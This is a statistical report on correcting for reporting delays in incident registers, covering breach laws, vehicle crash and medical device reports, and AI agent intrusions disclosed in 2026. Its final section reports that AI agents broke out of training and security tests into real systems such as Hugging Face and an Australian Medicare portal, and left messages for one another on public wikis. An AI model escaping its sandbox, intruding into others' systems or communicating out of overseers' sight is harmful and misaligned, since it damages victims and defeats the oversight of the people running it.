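*Identification of the age-period-cohort model and the extended chain-ladder model* (Kuang, Nielsen and Nielsen, 2008) shows that the data can't determine the slopes of the three trends but can determine changes in slope. Four neighboring cells are enough to see this. In the table, 64 × 40 equals 80 × 32, so the ratio of the two products is 1, as it is whenever all the trends are steady. If calendar growth had jumped from 25% to 50% in the last quarter, the 40 would be 48 and the ratio would be 1.2. An analyst would know that something had sped up, but not what either growth rate was.

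A changed delay can also push that ratio away from 1, but in a larger triangle it leaves a different pattern from a jump in one calendar quarter. The jump disturbs blocks of four cells along a diagonal, whereas a delay that changes starting with the incidents of one quarter disturbs the blocks between that quarter's row and the row above. This is why the diagonals and rows are inspected separately.

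Adding a full set of calendar effects to the chain ladder leaves little data in a short triangle to test whether those effects are real. According to *Generalized Log-Normal Chain-Ladder*, a triangle with k periods then has 3k − 3 values to estimate. Four quarters give ten cells for nine values, which leaves one spare cell for the test, while six quarters give 21 cells for 15 values, which leaves six.

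To separate the slopes, the analyst has to assume something from outside the triangle. Avanzi and colleagues allow calendar effects only in isolated quarters, so they assume there was no steady calendar trend. If there was one, it would appear in their model as a trend in breaches. When the analyst has already adjusted for changes in the amount of business, Venter suggests keeping the calendar trend and dropping the occurrence trend instead. For AI incidents, counting the companies that have ever filed a report would help. If the rise in reports comes entirely from companies filing for the first time, growing awareness of the law is the more likely explanation.

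The newest quarter is the hardest to assess because its row has only one cell. Waiting one quarter often helps. For Maine, Avanzi and colleagues found 27% more reports than their model predicted in the second quarter of 2018 and 21% fewer in the next quarter. The reports had come early, so the surplus was little evidence of a change in the number of breaches.

### Relying on recent reports

The simplest remedy is to calculate the development factors from recent diagonals only. In the six-quarter register, using only the latest diagonal raises the Q6 estimate from 61 to 98, which is almost exactly right. But at the end of Q4, when the slowdown had just begun, the same method would still have given 50, because it can't detect a slowdown until a slow quarter has been counted a second time.

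It also makes the estimate noisier. In the four-quarter register used earlier to explain the chain ladder, the first development factor came from three quarters of data and added about 8 reports to the standard error of the Q4 estimate. It would add about 14 if calculated from the latest quarter alone. One unusual diagonal can then dominate the result, and if the delays never changed, the analyst has discarded useful data needlessly. Venter therefore recommends this only when the residuals show that the factors are changing. For the insurer with the erratic diagonals, the Casualty Actuarial Society selects an average of the latest two years.

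Epidemiologists do something similar with daily data. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) sets a maximum reporting delay of T days and fits the model only to the last T days, so that the estimated delay reflects current reporting rather than the whole outbreak. This also speeds up the calculation, which matters to people rerunning it during an emergency. An AI incident register can't copy this method directly, because a window as long as its longest reporting delay might cover the entire time the register has existed.

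A model can keep the old data if it lets the delay change gradually. Avanzi and colleagues did this with a ramp term, which tilts their delay curve a little further each new quarter. This adds only a few parameters, and reports from before the ramp still help determine the curve's basic shape.

The end of the ramp is a problem because the assumption that delays kept lengthening accounted for about 100 of the breaches estimated for Indiana's newest quarter. It would be sensible to publish one estimate that assumes the ramp continued and another that assumes it stopped a year ago.

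### Nowcasting disease outbreaks

Epidemiologists have corrected for late reports since the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, when a diagnosis could take months to appear in national statistics. Current systems do the same for dengue, COVID-19 and mpox. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) calls reporting delay a censoring problem, "albeit one for which the data will eventually become available". It also notes that the delay varies from place to place, depending partly on how closely local health workers follow the reporting rules. Reporting delays probably vary between companies in the same way.

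The more recent systems are often Bayesian. They combine the reports with prior beliefs about how quickly cases and delays can change, and they produce a range of plausible totals. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) describes a model that has two linked parts:

- The expected number of new cases follows a random walk on a logarithmic scale. It can rise or fall, but the model treats a large jump from one day to the next as unlikely.
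- The delay part estimates the chance that a case still waiting will be reported on a given day. This chance can change from week to week with the date when symptoms began, and from day to day with the date of the report, for instance because offices do less on Sundays.

A quarterly AI register could use the quarter of the incident and the quarter of the report in place of weeks and weekdays. Modeling the chance that a waiting incident is reported accounts for the fact that a surge in reports leaves fewer incidents to report later, which multiplying the counts on a diagonal does not. Suppose 60 incidents are waiting and companies normally report half of them in the next quarter. If a warning from the regulator raises that share to three-quarters, 45 reports arrive instead of 30, leaving 15 incidents for later instead of 30. The model therefore predicts a lull after the surge, as happened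 in Maine. The analyst still has to choose a maximum delay, which, according to the study, must be long enough to cover the real delays.

There is some evidence that the choice of model matters. Stoner, Economou and Halliday (2020), in *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases*, compared several models on daily hospital deaths from COVID-19 in England. In a rolling test, they went back to a series of past dates, gave each model only the reports available on each date, and compared its estimates with the complete counts. Their model had consistently smaller errors, less bias and narrower ranges than the others. This is encouraging for Bayesian methods in general, but the test used daily deaths for a whole country, and a register with five incidents a quarter provides much less data.

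With so few reports, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Suppose an analyst sees 27 reports and considers two explanations: 67.5 incidents with the usual 40% reported so far, or 135 incidents with 20% reported. Both predict 27 reports, so the count doesn't change their relative probabilities. If the analyst initially gave unchanged delays an 80% probability, it remains 80%, and the average estimate is 0.8 × 67.5 + 0.2 × 135 = 81 incidents. A Bayesian model makes this assumption explicit and lets others change it, which is better than hiding it in a development factor, but it doesn't solve the identification problem.

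Pooling data across registers may help more. *A Bayesian spatio-temporal nowcasting model for public health decision-making and surveillance* (2021) estimates COVID-19 cases for each county in Ohio with a model that links the counties, so estimates for a county with few cases can draw on data from the others. A similar model could estimate a shared delay pattern for the AI registers of California, New York and Illinois, adjusting for their different deadlines. The gain would be smaller than from the same number of independent reports, because the same developers will report to all three.

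### California's SB 446 as a dated break

When the reporting rules change on a known date, the analyst can let the delay pattern change on that date too. This has an advantage over a ramp because the law sets the date in advance, so the analyst can't choose it to improve the model's fit.

SB 446 changed the reporting deadlines in California's data breach law. Governor Newsom signed it on 3 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Pillsbury's *California Data Breach Notification Requirements*. A company now has 30 days from discovering a breach, or being told of it, to notify the people affected. If it has to notify more than 500 Californians, it must also send a sample of the notice to the attorney general within 15 days of notifying them. The attorney general's copy previously had no specific deadline, according to LexBlog's *California Amends Breach Notification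 Statute* (2025).

The change may be less drastic than it looks. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that only about 10% of California notices from 2020 to 2025, among those with both dates, would have met a 30-day limit. That comparison appears to count from the date of the breach, while the legal deadline runs from discovery. Many of the companies that missed the limit may have sent their notices soon after discovering a breach that had gone unnoticed for months.

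According to the California State Senate's analysis of the bill, a company may still delay notification if law enforcement needs it to, or for as long as necessary to determine the scope of the breach and restore its systems. Companies are most likely to use these exceptions for complicated breaches, which tend to be reported slowly.

If companies comply, four things should happen to the triangle.

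The break should run along a diagonal, because the new deadline depends on when a company discovers a breach and so also speeds up reports of 2025 breaches discovered in 2026. Changing the delay pattern only for rows starting in 2026 would miss this effect. The register doesn't record discovery dates, so the closest substitute is to change the pattern for all reports received from January 2026 on, although some early ones will concern breaches discovered under the old rules.

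A shorter reporting delay should cause a temporary bulge in reports. Suppose companies discover 100 reportable breaches a quarter, and the average time from discovery to the attorney general falls from 75 days to 40. (These numbers are invented.) Reports now arrive 35 days earlier on average, which adds about 38 reports during the changeover. After that, the register goes back to receiving 100 a quarter. A plain chain ladder would multiply the extra reports as if they came from extra breaches, and so overestimate the total.

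The share of reports arriving in the first quarter should rise, and the first development factor should fall. Avanzi and colleagues found that the first-quarter share averaged less than 15% across the states in 2021. Suppose it was 12% in California and the law raised it to 18%. An analyst who kept using 12% would estimate 150 breaches for a quarter that had 100. Even perfect detection wouldn't bring the share close to 100%, because a company that discovers a breach late in a quarter can lawfully report it in the next. If every company discovered its breach immediately and then took the full 45 days to report it, only about half of the reports would arrive in the quarter of the breach. Monthly columns would show the law's effect more clearly.

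The long tail should barely change, because it consists largely of undiscovered breaches. That would fit with Maine, where the 30-day deadline had no visible effect on the average delay.

Comparing California with another state would help show whether the law is responsible. Godfrey (2026), in *Delayed Breach Notifications Draw Intensifying Scrutiny from State Attorneys General*, writes that attorneys general increasingly treat late notice as an offense in its own right, which could speed up reports everywhere. Washington is a good candidate because its register has the same 500-resident threshold and it already had a 30-day deadline. If first-quarter shares rise in California but not in Washington, SB 446 is the likely cause. But the comparison may understate the law's effect, since a company that hurries to meet California's deadline will often notify Washington at the same time.

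Modeling the change as a break initially leaves little data for estimating the new delay pattern, because all of it must come from after the change. At the end of March 2026, the analyst had only a single diagonal. With so little data, the analyst can keep the shape of the old delay curve and estimate only how much faster reports move along it. The new law may also push companies to report breaches that they would previously have kept quiet about. The ultimate count would then rise together with the speed of reporting, and the first few diagonals aren't enough to separate the two effects.

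AI registers will need the same treatment whenever a legislature changes a deadline or a definition. The office that keeps the register should record the date of each change, including smaller ones such as a new form or a backlog in data entry. If a developer quietly starts taking longer to report, the office will have no date to record, and the analyst can rely only on the checks.

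## Delays in mandatory reports of vehicle crashes and medical device failures

Companies in the United States must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and certain failures of medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Some of these vehicles and devices run on AI. Both agencies publish the reports with dates, and their years of data can show how companies behave under a reporting deadline, which the registers for frontier AI are too new to do.

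### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in June 2021 and amended it in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The order applies only to the carmakers, suppliers and operators that NHTSA names, and it covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system (ADS) does all of the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep paying attention.

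Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. Severe crashes are those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, a crash also counts as severe if a vehicle has to be towed away. Companies must report less severe crashes only for an ADS. The 2025 amendment, in force since 16 June of that year, changed several of the rules:

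| | Before the 2025 amendment | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe crashes | Generally within one or five days of notice | Within five days of notice |
| Less severe ADS crashes | No minimum damage | By the 15th of the next month; damage over $1,000, or less if the vehicle crashed alone or struck something |
| Two companies responsible for one vehicle | Both reported | One reports, unless the other has different information |
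| Month with no crashes | Report required anyway | No report |

In June 2026, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* listed no amendment later than the current order. That order runs until April 2028 and carries fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

Fewer reports after June 2025 therefore don't necessarily mean fewer crashes. The longer deadline for some severe crashes also changes the delay pattern. NHTSA removes the day from the dates it publishes, so the columns of a triangle can't be shorter than a month. Suppose that, under either deadline, a company learns of every severe crash immediately and files on the last permitted day. About 3% of its reports would arrive the month after the crash with a one-day deadline, and about 16% with a five-day deadline. An analyst who used the old pattern and expected 97% of reports to arrive in the month of the crash would underestimate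 the newest month's total by about 13%.

### Telemetry and the time to detection

All of these deadlines run from "notice", which the order defines broadly. A news story, a lawsuit or a customer's complaint is enough, even if the company hasn't verified it. But no deadline starts until the company hears of the crash, and how soon it hears depends largely on what its cars transmit.

Automated driving systems tend to record a lot of data and send it quickly. Level 2 cars, most of which are privately owned, vary much more. Some manufacturers receive crash data almost immediately, but NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with limited telemetry may learn of a crash only if the owner reports it, and the owner may not mention that the system was on.

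Suppose two hypothetical carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes in a quarter. The first detects 95 by telemetry and reports them that quarter. The second hears about 20 from owners and lawyers by the end of the quarter and another 20 later. A chain ladder fitted to the second carmaker's history would correctly raise its 20 to 40, but it can't account for the 60 crashes the carmaker never hears about. The second carmaker would seem to have fewer than half as many crashes as the first because its data are poorer.

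Telemetry also improves over time. If the second carmaker puts better transmitters in its new models, it will report crashes sooner and report a larger share of them. Both changes raise the early counts, so crashes could appear to increase in a pooled triangle when only detection has improved.

### Tesla's late reports

Good telemetry lets a company report crashes quickly, but it also makes the company's reports depend on one data system. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes an inquiry into Tesla that the agency opened on 19 August 2025. Tesla had submitted numerous reports of crashes that had happened "several months or more" earlier, though most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Many arrived in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. The preliminary explanation was a problem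 with Tesla's data collection, which Tesla said it had fixed.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 25 September, lists 123 reports with suspect delays. Many have consecutive numbers, such as 7393 to 7399 and 9709 to 9715, which is consistent with filing in batches. NHTSA asked when Tesla first had notice of each crash, what outages had affected its systems since August 2021, and whether faulty communication modules in the cars had caused the delays. It excluded modules damaged by the crash. Because a severe crash can damage the module, the worst crashes may not always come to light fastest.

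NHTSA revised the letter on 10 October and moved the deadline for Tesla's reply from 6 to 21 November 2025. The agency now asked whether Tesla had finished reviewing "older data" from sources that had failed to identify crashes as intended, and whether reports from any other source might be incomplete. It also asked why Tesla hadn't reported a crash that had killed four people, according to a newspaper. NHTSA still called the delays "potential" and had made no finding against the company.

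The question about incomplete sources matters most for an estimate, because crashes in data that nobody has reviewed are missing from the register altogether.

Whether Tesla missed a deadline may also vary from crash to crash. The definition of notice includes electronic information from any internal source, so the reporting period arguably began when crash data reached Tesla, even if no one had processed it, but presumably did not begin if the data never left the car. The triangle would show the same delay in both cases, so NHTSA needed the dates of notice to tell slow detection from slow reporting.

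### Cruise's incomplete report

A report can arrive on time and still leave out the most serious part of an incident. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise filed a one-day report on 3 October and a ten-day report on 11 October. Neither mentioned the dragging, although Cruise had given the agency a video that showed it. Cruise first described the dragging in an update on 3 November, 32 days after the crash. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of 26 September 2024, Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to submit a plan to improve its reporting. Cruise also reviewed its past reports and found four others that needed more detail, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

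In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had provided a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors deferred the charge for three years on condition that the company cooperate and run a compliance program.

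This crash belongs in the first development period of a triangle of all crashes, with a delay of one day, but in the second period of a triangle of crashes where an automated car dragged someone. NHTSA's charts use the latest version of each report, so they show the corrected account but not how long the correction took. The downloadable files have version numbers, and counts of a particular kind of harm should use the date of the version that first described it.

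### Late reports of medical device failures

The FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database is far larger. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as malfunctions likely to cause such harm if they happened again. They have 30 days from learning of the event, or five working days if it calls for urgent action to protect the public. According to MedTech Dive, the database doesn't mark which reports had the shorter deadline. Hospitals and importers must report too, but manufacturers supply more than 95% of the reports.

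*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, BMJ, 2025) measured these delays in all 4.4 million initial reports that the FDA received from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. The study compared the date the manufacturer gave for learning of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

| Time from manufacturer's notice to FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
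|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown (missing or invalid dates) | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* states that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That figure includes all the reports with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports, or 16% of those with usable dates, were demonstrably late. Two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months, so most missed the deadline by a wide margin. Reports on higher-risk devices were late more often, at 22.4% for the riskiest class and 6.9% for the least risky.

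Three of the 3,028 manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of the late reports. Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, gives their shares as 25.2% for Becton Dickinson (BD), 19.5% for Medtronic and 10.1% for Dentsply. Removing only these companies' late reports lowers the share of late reports in the database from 16% to about 8%.

Late reports also tended to arrive in large batches. One glucose monitor had a steady flow of on-time reports, and then all of its late ones, 7% of the study's total, arrived in the month the company recalled the device. BD told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of 2 million service records, going back to 2018, after an inspection in March 2020. It denied withholding customer complaints.

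BD's account shows how much a report's measured delay depends on the date of notice. A company could date its notice from the day a technician wrote the service record or from the day a reviewer recognized a reportable event, and the second choice would make the same report look punctual. Everhart and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers may have misreported dates and that the reasons for late reports can't be determined from the data.

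The pandemic probably explains some of the delays. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Medical Device Reporting and Investigation* describes 2,080 dental implant reports that one manufacturer apparently submitted in bulk. Their standard wording cited FDA guidance on reporting in a pandemic as the reason for storing them. Everhart and colleagues write that the regulations don't permit late reporting, whatever the intent. An analyst should still treat a temporary policy like this as a calendar effect rather than the industry's normal pace.

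The study's percentages are unsuitable for a chain ladder for two reasons. The study measures delay from when the manufacturer learns of the event, which leaves out the time to detection. It also selects reports by when the FDA received them, not by when the events happened. Suppose there were 50 events last year and 100 this year, and that 80% of reports arrive at once and 20% a year late. This year the FDA receives 80 punctual reports and 10 late ones, so 11% of the reports it receives are late, although 20% of events are reported late. A released backlog of late reports makes the late share too high instead.

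### AI-enabled devices in the same database

By August 2024 the FDA had authorized 950 devices that use AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports about such devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 594 of them (63%): a system that identifies microbes in patients' samples and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. The paper attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, which is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown, where the four largest product codes account for 82%. By either figure, a few products account for most of the reports, but Babic and colleagues caution that this may be because their makers are unusually diligent about reporting.

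The event date was missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 21.9% for devices in general. That leaves about 645 dated reports over 14 years, or roughly 12 a quarter, mostly about a few products. A triangle built from them would mainly reflect how quickly the makers of those products file reports.

Even the number of reports is uncertain. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that device naming systems have no codes for AI, so researchers have to screen reports partly by hand. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 reports about 36 of 691 devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found reports for 52 of 903 devices.

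Ren and colleagues also list 552 of the 903 devices as eligible for summary reporting, which lets a manufacturer group certain malfunctions in one report. Malfunctions make up 91% of the AI reports that Babic and colleagues found. If manufacturers use summary reporting widely, one row may represent many events, and the analyst may not be able to assign each event to its quarter.

### Building the triangles

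Both registers have the fields that a run-off triangle needs.

| Needed for | NHTSA's crash files | FDA's device database |
|---|---|---|
| Row | Month and year of the crash | Event date |
| Column | Month and year of first submission | Date the FDA received the report |
| Removing duplicates | Report ID, version, and an ID shared by reports of the same crash | Report number |
| Separating companies | Reporting entity | Manufacturer |

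For vehicles, the work might go like this:

1. Combine the current file with the archive. The current file has only reports received since 16 June 2025, so on its own it would contain spring 2025 crashes only if a company reported or updated them late.
2. Keep the first version of each report and one row per crash. NHTSA warns that its shared ID can be wrong when a field such as the vehicle identification number is missing, so some pairs need checking by hand.
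3. Keep only the kinds of crash that companies had to report both before and after the 2025 amendment.
4. Count crashes by the month they happened and the month of the first report.
5. Repeat this for ADS and Level 2 vehicles separately, and for each large manufacturer. In earlier years companies sometimes confused the two technologies, so old rows may need reclassifying.

For devices, *National Analysis of Adverse Events Involving Distal Radius Plate Systems*, a study of plates for wrist fractures, shows how to merge follow-up reports into the original by matching report numbers. Where the manufacturer has entered the date it learned of the event, the analyst can build one triangle for the delay from event to notice and another for the delay from notice to report, and see which delay is changing. This is an advantage over the breach registers that Avanzi and colleagues used. Everhart (2025)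 has published the BMJ study's files in *Data and Code for "Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers"*, and these would be a good start on the second triangle.

### How one backlog distorts a pooled estimate

Suppose that 140 reportable crashes happen every quarter, 40 of them in cars made by one manufacturer and 100 in everyone else's. Normally 60% of reports arrive in the quarter of the crash, 30% in the next and 10% in the one after. From Q1 to Q3, a data fault hides all of the one manufacturer's crashes. It repairs the fault in Q4, files the 120 old crashes in a single batch, and reports normally from then on. At the end of Q5, the pooled triangle looks like this:

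| Crashes that happened in | Development period 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Chain ladder estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 60 | 90 | 100 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Q2 | 60 | 90 | 140 | 140 | | 140 |
| Q3 | 60 | 130 | 140 | | | 163 |
| Q4 | 84 | 126 | | | | 180 |
| Q5 | 84 | | | | | 198 |

The estimates rise by 42% from Q2 to Q5, even though the number of crashes did not change. The batch raised the first three development factors to 1.65, 1.23 and 1.17, and the chain ladder applies them to Q5 as though every company's reports might arrive months late. The manufacturer that filed the batch now reports on time, so the method corrects for a delay that no longer exists.

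Earlier, at the end of Q3, the chain ladder would have made the opposite error, estimating 100 for every quarter, which is 40 too few. The development factors would have been constant, so the usual checks for a changed delay would have found nothing wrong.

Once the batch has arrived, the correction is fairly easy. Excluding growth during Q4 from the factor calculation lowers the Q5 estimate to 137. Separate triangles do slightly better, with a total of 140. The other companies' triangle gives 100, and dividing the manufacturer's 24 reports for Q5 by the usual 60% gives 40, assuming its repaired system is as fast as everyone else's. The 120 old crashes should stay in the counts for Q1 to Q3, when they happened, but their delays should be left out of the curve.

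That correction assumes that no other company has a backlog. This would be optimistic for the device data, since the glucose monitor's maker, the dental implant manufacturer and BD all released large batches of reports within a few years. It would be more honest to publish the estimate for normal reporting and state separately how much a hidden backlog at one of the largest companies could add.

A simple way to look for such a backlog is to count each company's reports every quarter. If a carmaker usually files 40 and then files three, with as many cars on the road as before, someone should ask the company whether its data system is working. Outsiders can run this check on NHTSA's files, which list the reporting company. The yearly summaries from the state AI registers will be anonymous, so only the offices that receive the AI reports will be able to run the check on them.

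## Reporting delays in the AI agent intrusions disclosed in 2026

Carmakers and device manufacturers must file their reports by a legal deadline, so outsiders can check whether a report was late. No such reporting routine existed in 2026 when AI agents (models that act on a computer without a person directing each step) got into other organizations' systems during training or testing. The public learned of these cases from developers, victims, researchers and journalists, often months later.

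The table lists 12 cases in order of when the activity began. Detection means detection by whoever ran the agents, and a dash marks a date missing from the accounts cited below.

| Case | Occurrence | Detection | Publication | Who made it public | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three incidents in security tests | Earliest in April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 91–120 for the earliest |
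| OpenAI: public wikis | From 11 May | — | Early September | Outside researchers, Reuters | About 120 |
| OpenAI: Wikimedia | From 12 May | — | By 7 October | Wikimedia Foundation | Up to 148 |
| OpenAI: first probing of Hugging Face | 13 May | — | 17 September (part of it on 26 August) | Outside researcher, through Reuters | 127 (105) |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | May | After outsiders found it | Mid-September | Nightingale Collective | Roughly 100–140 |
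| Google: three incidents in security tests | May | Late July | 18 September | Wall Street Journal, then Google | 110–140 |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Australia's prime minister | 97 |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 and 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 and 10 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | — | By 5 August | The institute | Up to 11 |
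| OpenAI: security test run by Irregular | — | Late July | By 5 August | OpenAI | — |
| Meta | — | Late July | 5 August | The Information, then Meta | — |
| Anthropic: State Department forms | — | — | 9 October | Anthropic; the New York Times named the target | — |

In eight of the 12 cases, someone other than the organization running the agents was the first to report the incident publicly, although OpenAI had already disclosed part of the May probing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged five days later that the agents were its own.

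The dates for Wikimedia and for the last four rows of the table come from announcements and news stories quoted in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026), an index kept by the programmer Simon Willison. Meta's date comes from a CNN story quoted there. A date marked "by" is the day Willison linked to an announcement, which may have been published slightly earlier.

### Time before and after detection

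The Medicare case has the most complete timeline, because Australia's government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. The 97 days from intrusion to announcement consist of at most 54 days from intrusion to detection, at least 29 from detection to OpenAI's email, and 14 from the email to the announcement.

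*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese criticized OpenAI for taking so long to report the intrusion and for writing to a general mailbox. The choice of mailbox added at most 36 hours, since Services Australia found the email within that time. But the prime minister's office didn't hear of it until nine days after it arrived, so the government was responsible for part of the delay in the last fortnight.

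The breach has two correct dates, depending on the time zone. The AI Incident Database gives 18 June, which was still the date in California. For a breach on the last night of a month, the choice of time zone would determine its row in a monthly triangle.

Four of the cases share a cause, so their delays are unusually easy to compare. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, ran the evaluations in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached real organizations. Its spokesperson said that the same security issues were behind Google's case and the others, and that all "relevant labs were notified in late July" (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Anthropic disclosed its case on 30 July and OpenAI by 5 August. Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, after the news site The Information had reported it. Google disclosed its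 case only when the Wall Street Journal asked about it, about seven weeks after the labs were notified.

Google did not think the incidents required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). In the Journal's account, quoted by Willison, Google's reasons were that the model hadn't harmed the companies and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. That standard is defensible, but Anthropic applied a different one. One of the three incidents it published also involved a model that stopped on its own after identifying its target as real. The same kind of event entered one company's public count in July and the other's in September.

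The reporting delay for the Hugging Face intrusion depends on the starting date. Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and the delay in the table starts on 11 July. OpenAI's technical report also describes agents reaching the public internet on 8 July and one agent using an exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May. OpenAI and the outside researchers found no evidence that the May activity was part of the July intrusion, so the table lists it separately. Treating all of this activity as one incident would lengthen the delay before OpenAI's announcement from 10 days to 69.

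The detection date is just as hard to establish. An internal team at OpenAI noticed disallowed internet access around 26 May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) counts both among the signs that the company failed to act on. Both came before the intrusion began on 11 July, so they cannot mark its detection, though either could mark the detection of the wider problem. A reporting form with a single "date discovered" field would let the company choose the date from which its own speed is measured.

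Most of the victims were no quicker to notice the intrusions. Hugging Face caught the intruder itself, but the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed nothing. OpenAI's employees realized that their agents were responsible for the activity on RubyGems, a software package repository, only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, attributes the RubyGems account to two people familiar with the matter.

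### How one disclosure led to others

Anthropic learned of its April incident because OpenAI disclosed a different one on 21 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its past security tests. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began the review, which eventually covered 141,006 runs. It identified the three incidents the next day and notified Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July.

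An incident in April was therefore detected after 85 to 114 days and published six days later. The transcripts had been available all along. If OpenAI had made its announcement in October, Anthropic might well have found its incidents then too, and the measured delay would have been three months longer for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's monitoring.

Irregular then began its own investigation and notified the other developers in the same week or soon after, which probably explains why OpenAI's and Meta's cases became public together in early August. OpenAI reviewed its past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face intrusion, and its security team recorded the Medicare breach during a retrospective review that August.

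Outsiders also searched for incidents. In early September, four researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another on public wikis since May. About a week later, three of the researchers reported the RubyGems case. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, then found the May probing of Hugging Face. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked whether agents had affected its own sites and found edits going back to 12 May.

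All 12 cases became public between July and October, but at least seven had begun by the end of June. Most of the rise in disclosures occurred because people had started looking for intrusions, and the chain ladder can't handle this kind of calendar effect.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the Hugging Face intrusion with OpenAI's cooperation. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. An investigation of only those days could not be expected to find the May cases, which other researchers uncovered without OpenAI's cooperation.

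The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had one of the shortest delays. Its agents were active from 25 to 28 July, when anyone running similar tests had fresh reason to check the logs, and it published within 11 days. Unlike a developer, the institute has no product to protect, so companies may not report as quickly. But their delays may also shorten as monitoring improves. Anthropic has promised to expand its continuous monitoring, and an OpenAI executive said in October that new monitoring would let staff stop training if models went online in ways they shouldn't. If these measures work, the delays of spring 2026 will be a poor basis for estimating those of 2027.

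More old cases may still be disclosed. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the Medicare hack had potentially compromised three other Australian government systems. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, and attorneys general of other states have asked the company to preserve documents.

### The cases by month

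The next table sorts the 12 cases by the month the activity began and the month it became public. Each case counts once, even if it involved several incidents. For Anthropic's July disclosure, the table uses the date of the earliest incident.

| Activity began in | Published by end of June | Published in July | Published in August | Published in September | Published in October | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
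| April | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| May | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| June | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| July | | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Month not known | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Public so far | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 12 | |

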